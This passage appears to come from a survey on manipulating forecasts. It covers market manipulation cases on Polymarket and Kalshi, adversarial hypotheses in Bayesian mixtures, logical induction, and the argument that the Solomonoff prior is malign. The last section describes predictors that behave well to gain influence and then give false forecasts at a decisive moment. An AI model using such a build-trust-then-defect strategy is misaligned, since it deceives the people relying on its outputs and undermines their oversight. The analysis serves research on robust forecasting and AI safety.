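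Dai, Jia and Yu adapt this idea to an all-or-nothing contract. In their model, someone buys a contract, one ordinary order for the asset follows, and a last order arrives just before settlement. If the buyer is a manipulator, she controls the last order and uses it only when the ordinary order has moved the price against her.

An ordinary buyer loses money in this model without trading with the manipulator. Suppose she holds an "up" contract, somebody sells the asset, and then somebody else buys it for ordinary reasons. Without manipulators, the purchase would cancel out the sale and leave her with an even chance of being paid. But the asset's market maker suspects that the buyer is a manipulator, so it raises the price by less, and in the study's numerical example her chance falls to about 37%. Averaged over all sequences of orders, a contract that costs 50 cents pays her 47% of the time,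 even though manipulators make only about 4% of contract purchases.

The same happens to buyers of "down". The contract's market maker can't sell both sides for less than 50 cents each, because anyone could then buy the pair for under $1 and collect $1 for certain. So the market maker keeps part of what ordinary buyers lose, whereas market makers in Kumar and Seppi's model only break even. In both models, manipulation makes the underlying market more liquid, since dealers worry less that a late order comes from someone with inside information. The underlying price becomes less informative in the newer model but stays just as informative in Kumar and Seppi's.

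### How strong the evidence of manipulation is

The researchers compared the last ten seconds of each window on Binance with the rest of it. After the contract's launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in those seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was 50% larger than in the months before Polymarket had any such contracts. In the 6% of windows where the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, the increase was almost four times as large as in the others. A price change caused by real news should last, but about a quarter of the final price movement in these undecided windows reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

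They then flagged the tenth of windows with the most lopsided finish, which came to 1,613 of 16,073 windows over eight weeks. In each of these, the imbalance in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times the window's typical level. Because the researchers chose to flag a tenth, the count doesn't estimate how often manipulation happened.

In some flagged windows, one side had at least a 90% chance on Polymarket with ten seconds left, and the late trading went against that side. The underdog won 34% of these windows, compared with 1% of similar windows without a flag. This shows that late trading could overturn a nearly settled bet, but it is weaker evidence of motive, since a burst of Bitcoin buying helps "up" win whatever the reason for it. Among all flagged windows with such a strong favourite, 304 bursts went against the favourite and 300 favoured it. A manipulator has little reason to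 help a side that is already winning, so some of the bursts probably had other causes.

One possible cause is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin for protection. The researchers reply that such a trader would have little left to protect once the result was nearly certain, and would have bought gradually instead of waiting for the last ten seconds.

They also identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the flagged windows and only about $90,000 in all the others. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the flagged windows, and everyone else lost $7.6 million. But the researchers selected these accounts partly because each had made at least $2,000 in flagged windows, so the group was bound to show a profit there, and some members may just have been lucky. The figures also leave out exchange fees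 and anything the accounts lost on Bitcoin.

The most persuasive evidence came from a change in the settlement rule. Bloomberg reported on the study on 15 July 2026, and on 30 July Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price. Since 14 August, the five-minute contract has used the average over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Before the change, the late increase in Binance trading was more than three times as large in undecided windows as in other windows. Afterwards the researchers detected no difference. This suggests that the extra trading was meant to move the settlement price, because people trading Bitcoin for other reasons would have had no reason to stop when the rule changed.

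Profits fell too. Using the same criteria, the researchers identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in flagged windows in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $8,000 in such windows in 79 days under the new rule. Traders who had only been lucky would also have stopped winning, so the change in Binance trading is better evidence than the fall in profits.

A longer window also appears to help. When Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled, late trading on Binance rose by only about 7%, and the price did not measurably reverse. In the model, more trading before the close usually moves the price too far from the settlement threshold for one order to change the outcome.

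Position limits, which do little against someone who wants to mislead the public, could work better here because they cap the manipulator's winnings. In the example above, a trader limited to 1,000 contracts would expect to gain about $230, less than the $300 she would lose on Bitcoin. However, she could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

The damage to the Bitcoin market was probably small. Price movements in the last ten seconds were about 15% larger than before, relative to the rest of the window, and part of the movement soon reversed. Anyone who traded in those seconds got a slightly worse or better price, while Polymarket bettors could lose their whole stake.

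Other contracts depend on things one person can alter. By April 2026, French police were investigating suspected tampering with a weather device after an odd bet on Polymarket, according to the radio station KVCR. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) mentions that prediction market operators caught George Santos, a former member of Congress, placing a bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address, which he could win by staying home.

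### A vote on whether Ukraine had agreed

Many of Polymarket's contracts concern events that no price feed can settle. For these it uses a system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a $750 bond, and others can challenge it (cryptonewz, 2025). If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote on what happened.

In March 2025, traders could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March, the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, although the two sides had not announced an agreement. The contract settled as "yes", so anyone who had bought "no" at 91 cents lost their whole stake despite being right that there was no deal. Anyone who looked up the final price would have concluded that Ukraine had agreed.

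Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a large token holder, who cast many votes for "yes" when others challenged the outcome. Traders Union's *Polymarket traders seek refund* values that person's tokens at more than $7 million. The holder's power depended on turnout. Tokens worth $7 million are a majority if the other voters have $6 million, but a quarter of the vote if they have $21 million.

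It is less clear that anyone voted "yes" to win a bet. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a pseudonymous Polymarket user, Tenadome, who blamed negligence. According to Tenadome, the decisive voters were the same large holders who vote in every dispute. Tenadome said they were mostly connected with UMA's team, did not trade on Polymarket, and ignored a clarification of the rules so that they could collect their voting rewards and avoid a penalty. If so, the system has a different weakness. Voters lose tokens for disagreeing with the majority, so they have a reason to vote for the answer they expect the others to choose, even if they think it is false.

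Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds. Traders in later contracts therefore had to consider how the token holders might vote as well as what might happen.

A dishonest voter could have won less than the $7 million that traders put through the contract, because that total counts a contract again each time it changes hands. But the vote may also have cost much less than $7 million, since the voter keeps the tokens. If the scandal reduced the value of $7 million in tokens by 5%, the voter would lose $350,000. The voter could cover that loss by buying about 385,000 "yes" contracts at 9 cents each, for a total of about $35,000, if buying that many didn't raise the price.

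Some later contracts had more money at stake. By early March 2026, traders had wagered more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes payouts on hold while traders argued over the timing of the attack. The dispute shows how much money can depend on the interpretation of an unclear event, though it isn't evidence of a dishonest vote.

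### A poll that nobody had conducted

A manipulator can also give traders false information instead of changing the settlement. Traders who believe it will move the price with their own money, and they may include those who would normally correct a false price.

In August 2026, an unknown company called Median Strategies published three invented election polls. One of them put the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman. Bass's campaign shared it and the California Post reported it. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, report that Bass's price on Kalshi rose from about 63 cents to 65 within fifteen minutes of the company's post. On Polymarket, the market had been quiet, with a typical trade under $10, but about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour shortly after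 the news appeared. The other two polls, on races in Wisconsin and Nevada, had no visible effect on prices.

The timing suggests that the poll caused the purchases, though a two-cent rise could have had another cause. There is no good evidence that anyone meant the poll to move the market. The 21-year-old behind the company called the polls a "short-term social experiment" and said that nobody had bet on the races. Michigan Public, citing two people who knew about his trading, reports that Kalshi checked his account and found no trades on the races. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, but this is weaker evidence because people can trade anonymously on its overseas platform.

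It would also have been a poor way to make money. Someone who bought 10,000 contracts at 63 cents and sold them all at 65 would have made $200 before fees, and might have struggled to find enough buyers.

Kalshi's spokesman said the episode proved that election markets are "a filter for misinformation", since prices barely moved while campaigns and news outlets accepted the poll. Whether traders filtered anything out depends on how they would have reacted to a real poll with the same figures. If a real poll would also have raised the price by two cents, they believed the fake one completely. A real poll might have had such a small effect because traders could reasonably have expected Bass to be ahead already.

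The New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne did check the polls, and left them out of their databases because the company would not explain who ran it or how it had collected the data. Mary Radcliffe, who heads research at FiftyPlusOne, told Peoples and colleagues that the polls might have got in if the company had given plausible answers to her questions.

### What each method costs

For comparison, Kalshi says that a trader recently pushed the price directly by putting more than $1 million into contracts on Spencer Pratt in a market related to the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and that this moved the odds for only nine seconds. This is the company's own account of one episode, and other pushes on election odds have lasted much longer.

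| Method | Money needed | Likely cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying contracts on Pratt | More than $1 million | Up to the whole stake if held to the end | Odds moved for nine seconds, according to Kalshi |
| Pushing Bitcoin, in the example above | About $301,000 for a few minutes | None on average; an expected profit of about $2,000 | Changes who gets paid about a third of the time |
| Voting with UMA tokens | More than $7 million in tokens | Any fall in the tokens' value | A "yes" payment without a deal |
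| Publishing a fake poll | Enough for a website | Almost no money, but possible prosecution | A rise of about two cents |

The cheapest method depends on what the manipulator wants. Someone can push Bitcoin's price to take other bettors' money, but this misleads few people because hardly anyone relies on a five-minute Bitcoin contract as a forecast. A token vote usually comes too late to mislead people about the future, although fear of a dishonest vote can distort the price for as long as the contract trades.

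For someone who wants a false election forecast, publishing a fake poll is the closest substitute for buying contracts, and a manipulator could do both. If the manipulator bought just after the poll came out, other traders would have an innocent explanation for the jump in price. They would have less reason to bet against it until somebody exposed the poll, which took several days in Los Angeles.

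## A mixture of hypotheses as a market with fixed budgets

A forecast can be manipulated even when nobody trades on it. Suppose a city wants to forecast each month's chance of a flood, and several engineering firms offer it models. The city doesn't know which model is best, so it averages their predictions, giving more weight to models that have predicted well. One of the firms also sells flood barriers, so it might submit a model that exaggerates the risk to raise the city's forecast and its own sales.

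Such a model is an adversarial hypothesis, a member of the average whose predictions are designed partly to influence whoever uses the forecast. The firm has the same motive as a manipulator in a prediction market. If the city averages the models in the standard way, its forecast follows the same arithmetic as the price in a market of Kelly bettors.

### Weights that behave like money

The standard way is a Bayesian mixture. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability for the next event. It starts with a prior weight, which reflects how plausible it seems before any evidence comes in, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture's forecast is the weighted average

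p = Σwᵢqᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i and qᵢ is its prediction. Once the outcome is known, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it. The new weight, called the posterior weight, is wᵢqᵢ/p if the event happened and wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/(1 − p) if it didn't.

For example, if two models have equal weights and give the flood probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40, the mixture's forecast is 0.60. If the flood comes, the first model's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.80/0.60, or two thirds, and the second's falls to one third.

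Two Kelly bettors with the same beliefs as the models and $50 each also produce a market price of 0.60, because the price among Kelly bettors is their average belief weighted by wealth. The first bettor buys about 42 "yes" contracts for $25, and the second buys the matching "no" contracts for about $17. If the flood comes, they end up with about $67 and $33, again two thirds and one third of the money.

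This happens at any price. A Kelly bettor with wealth w and belief q buys w(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p. If the event happens, each contract gains 1 − p, so her wealth becomes w + w(q − p)/p, or wq/p. If it doesn't, each contract loses p, and her wealth becomes w(1 − q)/(1 − p). These are the formulas for the posterior weights. As Beygelzimer and colleagues point out, Kelly bettors therefore redistribute their wealth according to Bayes' rule, so later market prices reflect the outcome even though no bettor changes her belief.

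They also simulated this with 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs about the probability of a repeated event, scattered between 0 and 1. The bettors traded for 150 rounds, and the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. After 15 rounds, when the event had happened ten times, the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two thirds.

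### A limit on the total damage

The comparison with money gives a short proof that a mixture can't do much worse than its best member. The usual measure of error here is logarithmic loss, ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome 0.90 has a loss of about 0.11, and one who gave it 0.10 has a loss of about 2.3.

Over a series of events, a bettor's wealth is multiplied each time by the probability she gave to the outcome, divided by the probability implied by the price. If L is the market's total loss and Lᵢ is hers, she ends up with

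wᵢ·e^(L − Lᵢ).

All the money in the market adds up to 1, so she can't have more than 1. Taking logarithms gives

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ).

The mixture's total excess loss over any member is therefore at most the logarithm of 1 divided by that member's prior weight. The limit is 2.3 for a member that starts with a weight of 0.1 and 13.8 for one that starts with a weight of one millionth, however many events the series contains. Beygelzimer and colleagues stress that the result holds for every sequence of predictions and outcomes, even if an adversary chooses them.

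The same reasoning limits the harm from admitting an adversary. If the city gives the barrier firm's model a prior weight of a and shrinks all the other weights in proportion, the mixture's total loss over its whole life can rise by at most ln(1/(1 − a)), whatever the firm's model predicts. This limit is about 0.01 for a weight of 1% and 2.3 for a weight of 90%.

A limit on total loss still allows many small errors. Suppose one member always gives the true probability and starts with a weight of 0.1. Each forecast that is d away from the true probability adds at least 2d² to the expected excess loss, so the expected number of errors that large is at most 2.3/(2d²). This limit is about 29 for errors of 20 percentage points or more, and about 460 for errors of five points or more. Small distortions can therefore last much longer than large ones, as they can in exchange prices.

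Not every method of weighting experts has such a limit. Multiplicative weights, a close relative of the Bayesian mixture, reduces an expert's weight by a set factor according to its errors. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) analyses a forecaster who uses this method to combine a malicious expert with an honest one who is right with a fixed probability in each round. The classical version "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts", though an adaptive version does better. The Bayesian guarantee depends on measuring error by the same logarithmic loss that determines the weights.

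### What a lie costs

The ratio of an adversary's weight to the true hypothesis's weight shows how quickly the adversary loses influence. If the true probability of a flood is q and the adversary predicts a, a flood multiplies this ratio by a/q, and a dry month multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − q). The logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds, therefore falls each month by an average of KL(q‖a), the KL divergence between the two predictions. A manipulator's expected loss under the logarithmic market scoring rule was also a KL divergence, multiplied by b, but that loss was in dollars rather than influence.

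With the scoring rule, a manipulator pays according to the displayed price, but a hypothesis loses weight according to its own prediction, which it may have to exaggerate greatly to move the average. Suppose the true chance is 0.10 and an adversary wants the mixture's forecast to be 0.18. With 90% of the weight, it only has to predict about 0.19, and its expected loss is 0.03 in the log-odds of its weight. With 10% of the weight, it has to predict 0.90, and its expected loss is 1.76, almost sixty times as much.

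Suppose the barrier firm's model starts with a weight of 0.9 and predicts 0.90 every month, while the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.1 and predicts 0.10. The table shows what happens if no flood comes.

| Dry months so far | Adversary's weight | True hypothesis's weight | Mixture's forecast | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
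| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 2.29 |

Each dry month divides the adversary's odds by nine. The excess loss approaches a limit of 2.30, and the first forecast accounts for 70% of that limit.

The first two months are both dry 81% of the time, but the adversary may be lucky. If a flood comes in the first month, which has a 10% chance, the adversary's weight rises to 0.99 and the forecast to 0.89. It then takes three dry months to bring the forecast down to 0.18.

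A more careful adversary would keep its influence longer. If its model predicted 0.20 instead of 0.90, the city's first forecast would be 0.19, nine percentage points too high. The model would lose about 0.04 in log-odds per month, so the true hypothesis would need about five years on average to catch up.

These times depend on how often events settle. If the city forecast yearly floods, the correction from 0.82 to 0.18 would take at least two years, and an official who acted on the first forecast would have bought barriers before any evidence came in. A hypothesis could also make undistorted predictions until an important moment, which is a harder problem than the constant exaggeration in this example.

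### Where the analogy fails

The barrier firm can't buy more weight for its model. The Romney trader on Intrade kept paying to defend his price, but an adversarial hypothesis that has lost weight can regain it only by predicting better than the rest. It also can't stake more weight than it has. A wealthy trader who stakes her whole fortune corresponds to a hypothesis that predicts a probability of 1. In the example, this would raise the first forecast from 0.82 to 0.91, but a single dry month would then permanently reduce the model's weight to zero.

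Fixed budgets also limit the true hypothesis. On an exchange, people who think a price is wrong can bring in new money before the outcome is known, but the mixture in the example stays at 0.82 until the first month is over.

The protection also fails if the firm can submit the same model under many names and the city gives every submission an equal share. Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, design a learning algorithm for this kind of setting, where some identities are honest and an attacker controls the others. They simulate a market in which each identity has a budget that caps the harm it can do. Honest experts can start with small budgets because Kelly betting makes those budgets grow exponentially on average.

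The experts in Kutty and Sami's design give advice one after another and earn money only by improving the current forecast, so an expert who repeats earlier advice earns nothing. In an ordinary mixture, by contrast, a hypothesis that copies the best member gains weight just as fast as the original. Kutty and Sami prove a limit on how far their algorithm can fall behind an ideal one run with knowledge of which experts are honest, over a whole series of forecasts. They assume that the forecaster learns the true parameters, such as the real probability of a flood, after each forecast, but in practice people usually see only whether the flood came.

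Real traders can also profit by figuring out what a manipulator is doing. Suppose the barrier firm's model is excellent on rainfall but exaggerates floods. Anyone on an exchange who noticed this could start copying the firm's rainfall bets and opposing its flood bets the next day. In a mixture, the rule "trust this model on rain and ignore it on floods" helps only if it was included from the start, because evidence changes the weights of existing members but can't add new ones. If the rule had a prior weight of one in a thousand, the mixture could lose up to 6.9 nats more than the rule before fully adopting it.

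Having a fixed set of members matters most when every member is wrong. If the adversary predicts 0.90, the only other member predicts 0.60 and the true chance is 0.10, the weight moves to the member predicting 0.60 and the forecast settles there. The limit on excess loss still holds, but only relative to the mixture's members. The city could add a better model later, but it would have to decide how much weight to take from the others, whereas a new trader in a market brings her own money.

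Markets often depart from the Bayesian pattern. If the two members in the worked example were bettors who each staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, the price would still start at 0.82, but two dry months would lower it to 0.74 and then 0.64, instead of 0.50 and 0.18. Cautious betting protects everyone's wealth, including the adversary's. In simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues where bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed much more evenly spread after 150 rounds, and the price kept overreacting to recent events.

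The identity also requires every "yes" contract to have a matching "no" contract among the bettors. In *Interpreting prediction markets*, Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid studied Kelly bettors who instead arrive at random and trade one at a time with an automated market maker. They prove that the price then follows stochastic mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes noisy steps towards a target, in this case the traders' average belief.

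The steps can be large. In one simulation by Frongillo and colleagues, each trader had seen six flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The price was far from the average belief after almost every trade, but the running average of prices stayed close to it. They recommend averaging prices over time to estimate what traders think, at least when the market maker's b is small. This would also dilute a manipulator's brief push. A Bayesian mixture doesn't have these swings from trade to trade, since all its members contribute to every forecast at once.

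### Do the adversary's losses improve the forecast?

In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator can make a price more accurate because her losses reward better-informed traders. Something similar seems to happen in a mixture, where the weight the adversary loses goes to the other members. But this transfer doesn't change the other members' weights relative to one another.

Suppose the adversary has a weight of 0.8 and predicts 0.90, while the true hypothesis and an honest but mistaken one have weights of 0.1 each and predict 0.10 and 0.30. After a dry month, their weights are about 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29. The true hypothesis now has 9/7 times the weight of the mistaken one, because they gave a dry month probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70, and the ratio would be the same without the adversary. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio between two hypotheses' weights changes only according to their own predictions,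 so a third hypothesis doesn't affect it, however much weight it loses.

Hanson and Oprea's effect arises because their informed trader chooses to learn more when there is more to gain. A hypothesis is a fixed rule that makes the same predictions however much weight it could gain, so the mixture would benefit only if somebody outside it responded. If the city paid firms for the weight their models gained, the true model in this example would earn its owner a reward for 27.5 points of weight in the first month. Without the adversary, the two honest models would each start with half the weight, and the true one would gain only about six points. The larger reward might pay for better research, but the city would have to trust the exaggerated forecast less in the meantime.

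The other half of their result is that traders subtract a manipulator's expected push. The city can partly do the same when it chooses the prior weights. If it suspects the barrier firm and cuts the prior weight of the firm's model from 0.9 to 0.5, the first forecast falls from 0.82 to 0.50, the same level it would reach after one dry month with the original weight. But the city has to make this correction itself, before the mixture starts, and if its suspicion is wrong, it penalises an honest firm's model.

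### A market open to every efficient trader

A mixture could correct more kinds of error if its members could see the forecast and bet against it. Logical induction works this way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed the method to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to this problem.

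One of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples is the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory can't express doubt about it. If the statement is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and the theory requires anyone certain of those rules to be certain of everything that follows from them. They instead treat each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability. A slow process of deduction adds statements to a list as it proves them.

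The traders are computer programs. On each "day", meaning a step in the calculation, a program decides how much of each share to buy or sell at any given set of prices. A trader counts as efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every scenario that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can wait for the proof and then buy one share a day, gaining 50 cents each time at no risk. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it.

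Traders don't need opinions about the statements themselves. If a statement costs 45 cents and its negation costs 35, a trader who buys both pays 80 cents and is sure to get $1. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as the main difference from ordinary mixtures, whose members have to predict the world. This difference partly solves the problem of the missing rule in the flood example, because the market contains every efficient strategy, including any for spotting a manipulator and betting against it.

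It also contains every efficient strategy for manipulating prices, so the construction needs budgets. The construction lists all the efficient traders in order and runs several copies of each, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could take the copy's losses beyond its budget. It then multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and doesn't let trader k trade before day k. The first trader on the list can therefore lose at most $1 in total, the twentieth about two millionths of a dollar, and all of them together $2.

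Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders would gain almost nothing in any scenario. The permitted gain halves every day, so the traders together never gain more than $1. No trader can exploit the market, because an exploiter's unlimited gains would eventually exceed the others' limited losses and push the total above $1.

Such prices exist only because traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. For example, a statement might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would want to trade at every price. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

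Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement converges in a market that satisfies the criterion. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high. Prices of provable statements approach $1, prices of refutable statements approach zero, and prices of statements that can be neither proved nor refuted settle in between. If an efficient program can list an endless series of theorems, one per day, the price of each day's theorem on that day also approaches $1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. No manipulator can prevent any of this, because its budget is finite.

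### Why there is no deadline

All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a market that satisfies the criterion will still satisfy it if you set every price to zero on day 23. The same is true if somebody fixes the prices for the first million days. Traders can make only a limited profit in a limited number of days, and the criterion only rules out unlimited profit.

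There is also no general way to calculate when prices will become reliable. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin, such as one cent, and compute a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement were provable. We could then determine whether a statement was provable by searching for a proof while checking its price after the computed days, for smaller and smaller margins. If there were a proof, the search would eventually find it. If not, the price would settle below $1 and eventually fail one of the checks. But no program can decide for every arithmetical statement whether it is provable, so no program can compute these days.

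Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm limits each trader's total profit, but the limit can be enormous. All the traders together gain at most $1 and the others can lose at most $2, so a trader that takes no risks can gain at most $3 after the algorithm scales down its orders. For the twentieth trader, that limit is about $3.1 million before scaling. If it bought one share a day of a proved statement that still cost 50 cents, the error could last about six million days before the trader reached its limit. Larger orders would reach the limit sooner. But the first trader to recognise a particular manipulation might be number 1,000 on the list, and its limit in dollars would have 302 digits.

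A rich manipulator can delay the correction further. The post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* proves that any prices that satisfy the criterion could come from a market containing all the efficient traders and one additional trader who takes the other side of their bets. This trader needs only a finite budget, because the others can't make unlimited profits. Conversely, if a manipulator with a trillion dollars joins the efficient traders, they can win at most a trillion dollars from her. Because that amount is finite, the market satisfies the criterion even if she spends all of it on keeping one price wrong.

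## Adversarial hypotheses that predict well until it matters

The barrier firm's model in the earlier example exaggerated the risk of a flood every month, so it soon lost its influence. A more patient firm would submit a model that agrees with the best forecast in ordinary months and exaggerates only when a lot of money depends on the answer. The limit on the mixture's total logarithmic loss still holds when the mixture includes such a model, but that total counts every forecast equally, whether or not anyone acts on it.

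### Saving influence for one forecast

Suppose the city's mixture starts with a weight of 1% on the firm's model, 3% on the true hypothesis and 96% on mistaken models. For ten years, the firm's model makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis. Bayes' rule changes the ratio between two weights only when the predictions differ, so the firm's model stays at a third of the true hypothesis's weight. The mistaken models lose almost all of their weight, which leaves about 25% on the firm's model and 75% on the true hypothesis.

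The council will then hire temporary barriers for $5 million if the forecast chance of a flood in the coming month reaches 30%. The true chance is 10%, but the firm's model predicts 90%, so the mixture's forecast is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30, and the council hires the barriers. If the month is dry, the weight of the firm's model falls below 4%, but by then the firm has been paid.

The mixture's total loss does not show that the firm's model led the council to waste $5 million. In the dry month, forecasting 0.30 instead of 0.10 added about 0.25 to the loss. But without the firm's model, the mixture would have been slower to abandon the mistaken models, which would have added about 0.28 over the ten years. Including the firm's model therefore lowered the total loss slightly.

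The same strategy works against multiplicative weights. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) point out that a malicious expert's relative weight changes only when it disagrees with the honest one. Bayraktar shows how much a malicious expert that knows each outcome in advance can gain by timing its lies. If the honest expert is right 90% of the time and the malicious one has to fix its whole plan beforehand, the forecaster's long-run error is 10%, the same as the honest expert's. A malicious expert that adapts can raise the error further, but not above 19%. It can, for example, lie, then tell the truth until a mistake by the honest expert restores the lost weight, and then lie again. If the two start with equal weights and each mistake halves an expert's weight, this raises the error to 11.5%.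 A Bayesian mixture that contains the true hypothesis is less exposed to this cycle, because an adversary that can't foresee outcomes can't expect to win weight back from the truth.

A model can avoid even the later loss of weight if the decision prevents anyone from testing its prediction. If the firm's model exaggerates only the damage the city would suffer without barriers, and the council hires the firm, nobody finds out how much damage there would have been. Programs that choose their own actions are especially vulnerable. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts on a mixture of all computable hypotheses, can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely because it doesn't explore enough to correct it.

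### A mixture that contains every program

The city could refuse submissions from anyone with barriers to sell. It could also build the mixture without any submissions, by including every possible rule and giving simpler rules more weight. The best-known mixture of this kind is the Solomonoff prior. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output a sequence of data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Its forecast is a weighted average of the predictions of the programs whose output matches the data so far. A program's length depends on the programming language, so each language gives a different version of the prior.

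In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that this prior is "malign" because some of its most heavily weighted programs would contain intelligent beings who would predict well to gain influence and then use it. The fullest account is Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time, and a very short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life, and that 2 more could specify which cell to read as the program's output and how often to read it. The total is about 16 bytes, though Xu gives a range of 10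 to 1,000.

Some beings in such a universe might work out its laws and see how short a program could simulate their universe. They would then know that they could change the forecasts of anyone elsewhere who uses the prior by controlling the places a simple program is most likely to read. They would have a reason to do this if they cared about events in other universes. For example, if someone uses the prior to decide which program to run next, the beings might get that person to run one that serves the beings' purposes.

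Their program has influence only if its output matches the data that the forecaster has already seen. The beings would therefore simulate other universes, look for people using the prior to make important decisions, and reproduce those people's data. At the decisive moment, they would output a false continuation, following the same strategy as the barrier firm.

They also need about as much weight as the honest program. For data from a camera on Earth, the honest program has to contain the laws of our universe and directions to the camera, which could be long. The beings' program can leave out the directions, because the beings work out for themselves which data to reproduce. They can also ignore cases where they have nothing to gain. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is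 important. Concentrating on those cases multiplies their weight there by a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly. A rule such as "copy the true hypothesis until month 120, then predict 0.90" is longer, because it has to specify the date and the false prediction. But Xu says the beings' program contains no such instruction. The switch comes from their plans, which come from the same few bytes that produced everything else in their universe.

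Groups of beings with different goals might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that a single universe could dominate. Even a hundred equally influential groups could avoid a stalemate if each acted with 1% probability and otherwise left the forecast alone.

### A difference of a few bits

In the flood example, the firm's model had a third of the true hypothesis's weight. A program has that share if it is about 1.6 bits longer than the true hypothesis's program. At 10 bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight and can move the 10% forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while at 10 bits shorter it determines the forecast almost completely. The argument therefore depends on comparing two unknown lengths to within a few bits, but Xu's range for the beings' universe alone spans almost 8,000 bits.

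Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, at first rejected the argument for a different reason. If the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, perhaps that probability is correct and everyone should take it seriously, in which case the beings are not distorting anything. Wyeth partly changed position after realising that the prior leaves out people's knowledge that any forecaster is a physical object, such as a computer or a brain. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a computer. The beings' program avoids most of these extra bits because the beings imitate only data that decision-makers see, so part of their advantage comes from a defect in the prior.

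Wyeth doubts the advantage is large. If a short program can produce a universe full of intelligent life, then a short program can also describe what intelligence is, and the honest program can use that description to find intelligent observers in our universe. The beings' universe must also have simple laws, produce life early enough that specifying the date takes few bits, and contain inhabitants who have enormous computing power and want to use it to influence strangers. Wyeth finds no obvious flaw in the logic but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

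Wyeth also expects the beings' program to lose weight over time, as one important moment after another passes without interference. Wei Dai, whose reply to an earlier post Wyeth quotes, had described how the beings could avoid this. They could end each simulation soon after its moment of interference and restart it from a later point in the undisturbed history. New simulations would then replace the ones the data had ruled out.

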